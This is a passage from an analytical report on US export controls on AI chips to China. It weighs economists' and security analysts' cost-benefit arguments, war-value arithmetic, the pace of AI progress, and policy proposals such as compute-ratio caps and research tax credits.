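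The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* reports that the Ministry of Commerce threatened to retaliate over the November rule on rented compute but also asked for talks. As of early December, Beijing does not appear to have carried out the threat. A week after making it, the ministry extended the suspension of the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony to January 27, 2027. The license requirement for legged robots came six days later, but it covers buyers everywhere, and Beijing did not present it as a reply to the chip rule.

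The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero told NDTV that Chinese officials know Trump's advisers disagree about chips and regard Trump as their best hope of stopping further controls. Cutting off rare earths would end the truce and strengthen the advisers who want to go further. Beijing loses little by waiting, because the threat remains effective until it is used. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The pause on China's wider rare-earth controls expires on January 10, five weeks before data centers must have licenses for the Chinese customers they already serve.

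## How economists and security analysts weigh costs against benefits

The chip controls have cost American companies some sales, slowed Chinese developers somewhat and given Chinese suppliers more customers. Whether the controls are worthwhile depends on how much each effect matters. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant who wants looser controls, complains in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework* that officials did no cost-benefit analysis for the October 2022 controls. As a result, he argues, their supporters can't say what security gain makes up for the cost. Many supporters of strict controls would also like to see such an analysis. People outside government have tried to weigh the effects themselves, and they often reach opposite conclusions from the same facts.

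### One set of facts, two verdicts

Macchiavelli argues in *Back & Forth 5* that the controls do more harm than good. He is one of the four economists who found that American suppliers lost revenue after BIS blacklisted their Chinese customers, and he reasons from this finding that controls reduce the profits of the companies whose technology Washington wants to protect. Navin Girishankar and Matthew Borman of CSIS accept that the controls reduce profits, that smugglers get around the controls, and that China may respond by inventing substitutes, but they still conclude that the controls protect the American lead.

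Economists and security analysts differ partly over what to measure. Macchiavelli counts what American companies lose, while Girishankar and Borman compare those companies with their foreign competitors. Suppose an American chipmaker earns $100 billion a year and a Chinese rival earns $20 billion. If an export control cuts these figures to $90 billion and $10 billion, the American company has lost $10 billion, but it now earns nine times as much as its rival instead of five times. Macchiavelli would count this as a loss, while Girishankar and Borman would count it as a gain. If the Chinese rival picks up the lost sales instead, it earns $30 billion, and the American company earns only three times as much. The control then fails by either measure, so comparing companies with their rivals doesn't always favor controls.

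Girishankar and Borman worry most that companies in other countries will take the sales, so that China gets the technology anyway and American companies lose the revenue. ITIF (2025) modeled a break in all chip trade and found that companies in South Korea, the European Union, Taiwan and Japan would gain about $62 billion of the $77 billion that American companies lost. That is a strong reason to bring allies into any broad control. Losing sales to foreign competitors is less of a concern for AI chips, because no company outside the United States and China sells a close substitute for Nvidia's.

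The two sides also disagree about what would have happened without the controls. Macchiavelli cites Huawei's 2023 phone, which contained an advanced chip, and DeepSeek's cheap models as signs that China is catching up. Girishankar and Borman reply that China might have advanced even faster with free access to American chips, since its drive for self-sufficiency began before the controls. They are right that progress after a control doesn't prove that the control failed. But they also cite China's continuing lag in chipmaking as a sign that the controls have delayed it, even though China lagged before the controls too. Macchiavelli is more cautious, conceding that there is little evidence on how much the controls spur Chinese innovation or theft, although the study of the 2007 rule provides some.

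Their time horizons differ as well. A control could slow China for five years and still leave it more independent in ten. Girishankar and Borman emphasize the delay, while Macchiavelli emphasizes the leverage that Washington loses once China no longer needs American technology. Girishankar and Borman admit that buying time is worthwhile only if the United States uses it to invest and innovate. Daniel Bob, a former Senate aide, thinks it hasn't. In *The Limits of U.S. Export Controls on China*, which he wrote for RealClearWorld in late 2025, he complains that Washington has been slow to pay out the $52 billion that Congress approved for the chip industry in 2022, and that some major factories won't be ready until 2028 or later. His complaint about factories is fair, but American cloud companies have used the same years to build far more AI data centers than their Chinese competitors.

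Neither side of the CSIS exchange estimates how much security the controls provide. Macchiavelli hardly discusses the military danger, and Girishankar and Borman describe it at length without saying how much the controls reduce it. The more a reader already fears China's army, the more likely they are to side with Girishankar and Borman.

### What a panel of economists expects

*Chip War*, from the University of Chicago's Clark Center, gives a wider sample of economists' opinions. In the second half of 2025, the center asked a panel of prominent American economists to respond to three statements, and weighted each answer by the economist's confidence.

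| Statement | Result |
|---|---|
| Chip controls will contribute substantially to US dominance of the industry over the next ten years | 57% uncertain; more of the rest disagreed than agreed |
| Chip controls will substantially raise China's presence in the industry over the next ten years | 63% agreed, 33% uncertain, 4% disagreed |
| Historians will judge that current sanctions, export restrictions and tariffs substantially improved the median American's welfare | 80% disagreed |

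The 80 percent result is the most striking but the least useful for judging the chip controls, because the statement combined them with tariffs, which most economists dislike, and concerned the median citizen's welfare. Darrell Duffie of Stanford thought the effect on prosperity was probably negative and the effect on security presumably positive, so he was uncertain about the net effect. Pinelopi Goldberg of Yale said that slowing China had little to do with the median citizen's welfare, though her research had convinced her that past controls did slow China.

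The panel's comments, which the Clark Center published with the votes, show the same disagreements as the CSIS exchange. Anil Kashyap of Chicago expected China's presence in the industry to grow anyway, which makes it hard to attribute the growth to American policy. Goldberg said that if China came to dominate the industry, it would do so despite the controls. David Autor of MIT considered chip-design software and lithography machines more important than the chips themselves. Ivan Werning of MIT thought the controls would probably work in the short term but was much less sure about ten years, and William Nordhaus of Yale doubted that the United States could stop the technology from leaking for more than a few years. An economist who thinks the next few years matter most could therefore support the controls even while expecting them to stimulate Chinese industry.

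### How small a change in the odds would repay the cost

Alekseev and Lin estimate from the US military budget that winning a conflict with China is worth 2.5 times annual GDP, or $75 trillion with GDP at about $30 trillion. This puts security in dollars, so it can be compared with lost sales. The figure is the value of moving from certain defeat to certain victory, so each percentage point added to the chance of winning is worth $750 billion. It already allows for the possibility that no war will happen, because Washington sets its military budget without knowing whether one will.

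Dividing the yearly cost of a control by this value gives the improvement that would repay it:

$10 billion ÷ $75 trillion ≈ 0.013%

A control that costs the United States $10 billion a year is therefore worth its cost if it raises the chance of winning by 0.013 percentage points, say from 60 percent to 60.013 percent. When Alekseev and Lin leave out existing stocks of weapons, they estimate that winning is worth only 36 percent of GDP, which makes the required increase about seven times as large.

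| Yearly cost | Points needed if winning is worth 250% of GDP | Points needed if it is worth 36% of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 0.013 | 0.09 |
| $50 billion (Huang's figure for the Chinese market) | 0.067 | 0.46 |
| $77 billion (ITIF's full decoupling) | 0.10 | 0.71 |

The true costs are lower than Huang's and ITIF's figures, because both figures measure sales instead of profits and other customers would buy some of the chips.

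Alekseev and Lin's model also relates the chance of winning to military strength. They studied how Western military spending had responded to the Eastern bloc's since 1950, and estimated that a country's chance of winning depends on roughly the square root of its strength. If two countries start out evenly matched, a 1 percent improvement in one's relative strength raises its chance of winning by about

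0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 1% = 0.125 percentage points

One of the 0.5s comes from the square root, and the other two are the country's chances of winning and losing. A control that costs $10 billion has to make the Chinese military about 0.1 percent weaker relative to the American one to justify that cost. A control that costs $77 billion has to make the Chinese military about 0.8 percent weaker.

In the model, the best American taxes on all exports to China improve the military ratio by 1.7 percent, which is worth about $160 billion a year by this arithmetic. If Beijing protects its military budget, the improvement falls to 0.3 percent, worth about $28 billion. The smaller improvement would still easily justify a policy costing $10 billion, but not one costing $77 billion.

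If one accepts a value near $75 trillion, whether controls strengthen or weaken the American position therefore matters more than the exact size of the lost sales. If controls raise the chance of winning by 0.1 percentage points, the United States gains $75 billion a year in security. If they help Huawei so much that the chance falls by 0.1 points, the United States loses $75 billion, as well as the sales. The $150 billion difference is three times Huang's figure for the entire Chinese market. His warning that a ban will strengthen Huawei therefore matters more than his complaint about lost revenue. ITIF's prediction about research also matters more than its sales figure, since a loss of research could weaken the United States for years.

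### Reasons to distrust the figure

No one could detect a change of 0.013 percentage points in the chance of winning a war that has never been fought. Supporters and opponents of a control can therefore always claim that it does that much good or that much harm. The same arithmetic could justify restricting many ordinary goods, so it appeals to the interest groups that Quah suspects of exaggerating threats.

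The figure may also be too high because Alekseev and Lin's model has only one adversary. It therefore attributes the entire US military budget to the contest with China, although some of that money goes to deterring Russia and to operations in the Middle East. The result also depends on whether the model includes the response of wages and prices to military spending. Including it raises the American value of winning from about 180 to 250 percent of US GDP and lowers the Chinese value from 225 to 140 percent, so that the United States, rather than China, appears to have more at stake.

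Even the lower Chinese value is about $42 trillion. Chinese officials who made the same calculation could justify very costly retaliation. The two countries' measures might then largely offset each other, while both countries bore the costs.

A more basic problem is that Alekseev and Lin treat the chance of war as fixed, whereas Thoenig (2024), in *Trade in the shadow of war*, lets it depend on trade. Suppose a war would cost the United States half a year's GDP, or $15 trillion, whoever won. If hostility over chips raised the chance of war by 0.1 percentage points a year, the expected cost would be $15 billion a year. That would outweigh the benefit of a 0.013-point improvement in the chance of winning.

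One version of the test avoids the $75 trillion figure. Alekseev and Lin assume that Washington sets its military budget correctly, so in their model another $10 billion for the American military would also raise the chance of winning by roughly 0.013 points. The test is then whether a control that costs $10 billion a year weakens China's military as much as an extra $10 billion would strengthen America's. A military planner could at least try to make that comparison, and might well prefer the extra spending to the control.

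### Whether AI is advancing quickly or slowly

The value of delaying China's progress in AI depends on how much models change during the delay. The H200s that BIS had approved by May would have shortened China's lag by roughly a month. A month hardly matters if models change little from year to year, but it may matter a great deal if each new model can break into computer systems that the last one could not.

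A policy that helps now and hurts later also looks better the sooner the critical period comes. Suppose controls improve America's chance in a conflict before 2030 by 0.1 points but reduce it by 0.2 points in a later one because Huawei has grown stronger. The controls are worthwhile only if the chance that the conflict comes before 2030 is more than two-thirds. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, reports that many leaders of AI companies expect computing power to keep improving models at a predictable rate. If they are right, superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in every field, could arrive within three to five years. People who believe this care most about the near term.

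Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (February 2026) makes the opposite case, arguing that AI progress has leveled off and that the leading models have become hard to tell apart. If so, a short delay would gain the United States little, while the controls would shut its companies out of the world's largest chip market. The commentary cites GLM-5, a Chinese model with strong coding skills, as evidence that the controls no longer constrain Chinese developers, because its developer, Zhipu, relied entirely on Chinese chips.

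The premise has not held up, because models kept improving quickly through 2026 in mathematics, programming and computer security. Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which can exploit software flaws, appeared within months of the commentary. Bloomfield and Gordon recount that in June the US government used export controls to shut off access to Anthropic's latest models for 18 days. The government is unlikely to have done that if it thought the technology had stalled. The example of Zhipu is also weaker now, because the November rule on rented compute threatens to delay the company's next model. Fast progress does not prove that superintelligence is near, but it removes the main reason Brookings gave for loosening the controls.

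Fast progress in AI alone doesn't justify strict export controls. In the Foreign Affairs essay *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Jake Sullivan, who helped design the 2022 rules, and Tal Feldman set out eight possible futures. These differ in whether AI is heading toward superintelligence, whether rivals can easily copy a breakthrough, and whether China is racing to build the best models. Their advice on export controls depends mostly on the pace of progress and the ease of copying.

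| AI progress | Copying a breakthrough | Chip controls that suit it |
|---|---|---|
| Toward superintelligence | Hard | As strict as Washington can enforce if China is racing |
| Toward superintelligence | Easy | Useful for buying time, but useless if China has good chips of its own |
| Slower | Hard | Still useful, if they don't hinder American sales in other countries |
| Slower | Easy | Little benefit; spreading American AI abroad matters more |

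AI in 2026 fits the "easy" row for fast progress in Sullivan and Feldman's scheme fairly well, because distillation has helped Chinese developers stay only months behind. That may weaken the case for a total ban. But Huawei still can't make enough good chips, so under the scheme the controls continue to delay China, though they will do so less as Huawei's chips improve.

Sullivan and Feldman advise the government to plan for the most likely future, protect itself against the worst, and consider which policies it could reverse, because nobody knows what will happen. A chip sale is hard to reverse because the buyer can use the chip for years. If Washington refuses a sale today, it can still approve it next year, but the customer may have switched to Huawei by then. *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, from the law and economics think tank ICLE, also calls for flexible rules that change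 with the technology. Such rules would add to the uncertainty that companies already complain about.

### What the policy proposals assume

Most participants in the dispute want something between free sales and a permanent ban. Their proposals differ mainly in their assumptions about Huawei, Beijing and the danger of older chips.

| Proposal | What it needs to work well | H200 sales in December 2026 |
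|---|---|---|
| Full ban | Nearly every chip does more harm than it earns, and Huawei can't replace it | No |
| Licensed sales of older chips | Chips behind the American frontier are fairly safe, and Beijing lets them in | Yes |
| Ceiling pegged to China's best chips | Buyers still want American chips that are no better than Huawei's | No |
| Cap on China's total compute | Washington can measure that compute | Only while the American lead is large enough |
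| Strict controls with tax credits | Lost sales reduce research, and credits restore it | No |

A full ban rests on the strongest assumption about harm, but its supporters can argue that it is easier to enforce, because inspectors who find a banned chip in China don't need to know whether the buyer is civilian. Supporters also tend to expect fast AI progress, which would make delaying China in the near term worth more than a later share of the Chinese market.

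The January 2026 rule is based instead on the assumption that a chip is acceptable to export if America has much better ones. Triolo would extend this idea by raising the threshold for "cutting-edge" chips to Nvidia's Rubin generation or its successor, Feynman, due in 2028. Blackwell chips would then fall below the threshold, although the best of them have more than seven times the processing performance of Huawei's Ascend 950. Triolo argues that no military has yet gained a decisive new capability from an advanced generative model. That is a reasonable objection to confident claims of harm, but waiting for proof would mean acting after the chips had reached China.

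In *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026) propose comparing exports with China's chips instead of America's. Nvidia is improving faster than Huawei, so a rule that keeps China a fixed number of generations behind Nvidia allows exports of chips that are further and further ahead of Huawei's. They would allow only chips that match the best China can produce in commercial quantities, so a single impressive prototype wouldn't raise the limit. The H200 would fail this test today but might pass in 2027 if Huawei can make enough of its next chip.

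The comparison is complicated because chips differ in several important ways, including arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth. Phillips-Robins and Tan put the H200's memory bandwidth at 50 percent above that of Huawei's older 910C, which implies about 3,200 gigabytes per second for the Huawei chip. Nvidia's H20 is much slower at arithmetic than the 910C but has a bandwidth of 4,000 gigabytes per second, so officials who set the ceiling by the 910C would have to decide whether to allow such chips. American companies might also struggle to sell chips that are no better than Huawei's, although large Chinese orders for RTX Pro 5500 cards suggest demand for weaker Nvidia products.

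Phillips-Robins and Tan would add a limit on quantity, because enough older chips can do the work of newer ones. They estimate that the United States has between 9 and 12 times as much AI compute as China, and would let exports reduce the ratio to about 8 or 9. Representative John Moolenaar would allow sales only while the ratio was at least 10. If the United States had compute equal to 50 million H100s and China had 4.6 million, Moolenaar's rule would leave room for 400,000 H200s:

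50 million ÷ 10 − 4.6 million = 400,000

A ratio of 8 would allow sales of 1.65 million. But if China had 5.6 million, Moolenaar's rule should allow no sales. Estimates of Chinese compute differ by much more than that.

Moolenaar suggests having intelligence agencies estimate the ratio once a year. Phillips-Robins and Tan object that the agencies aren't set up for this kind of commercial research, and that one mistake could cause a year's worth of orders to be wrongly approved or blocked. They want officials to choose in advance which mistake they would rather make. A government should pick a higher ratio if it fears Chinese progress more than it fears hurting American companies.

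A ratio would also need a rule on whether to count chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. If officials count them, the November 2026 restrictions will reduce China's total and so allow more exports to China. Washington would then be replacing rented chips, which an American ally can switch off, with chips outside that ally's control.

Bloomfield and Gordon intend their tax credits to make strict controls last. They note that the heads of Nvidia, Micron, Apple and Tesla traveled to Beijing with Trump in May, and argue that companies with so much to lose in China will keep pressing for looser rules. If credits made up for the lost sales, the companies would have less reason to lobby and more money for research. Bloomfield and Gordon concede that the credits could look like a handout to some of the world's richest companies, but believe the government can design them to increase research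 instead of profits.

The cost of a research tax credit depends heavily on which spending it covers. Suppose a chipmaker would spend $20 billion on research without help, and a 20 percent credit persuades it to spend $21 billion. If the credit covers all its research, the government pays $4.2 billion for $1 billion of additional work. If it covers only spending above $20 billion, the government pays $200 million. For the narrower credit, officials would have to guess what the company would have spent anyway, which is especially difficult when revenue is growing as fast as Nvidia's. Credits also can't replace the Chinese programmers who would have kept writing software for American chips, so Huang would still have a reason to oppose the controls.
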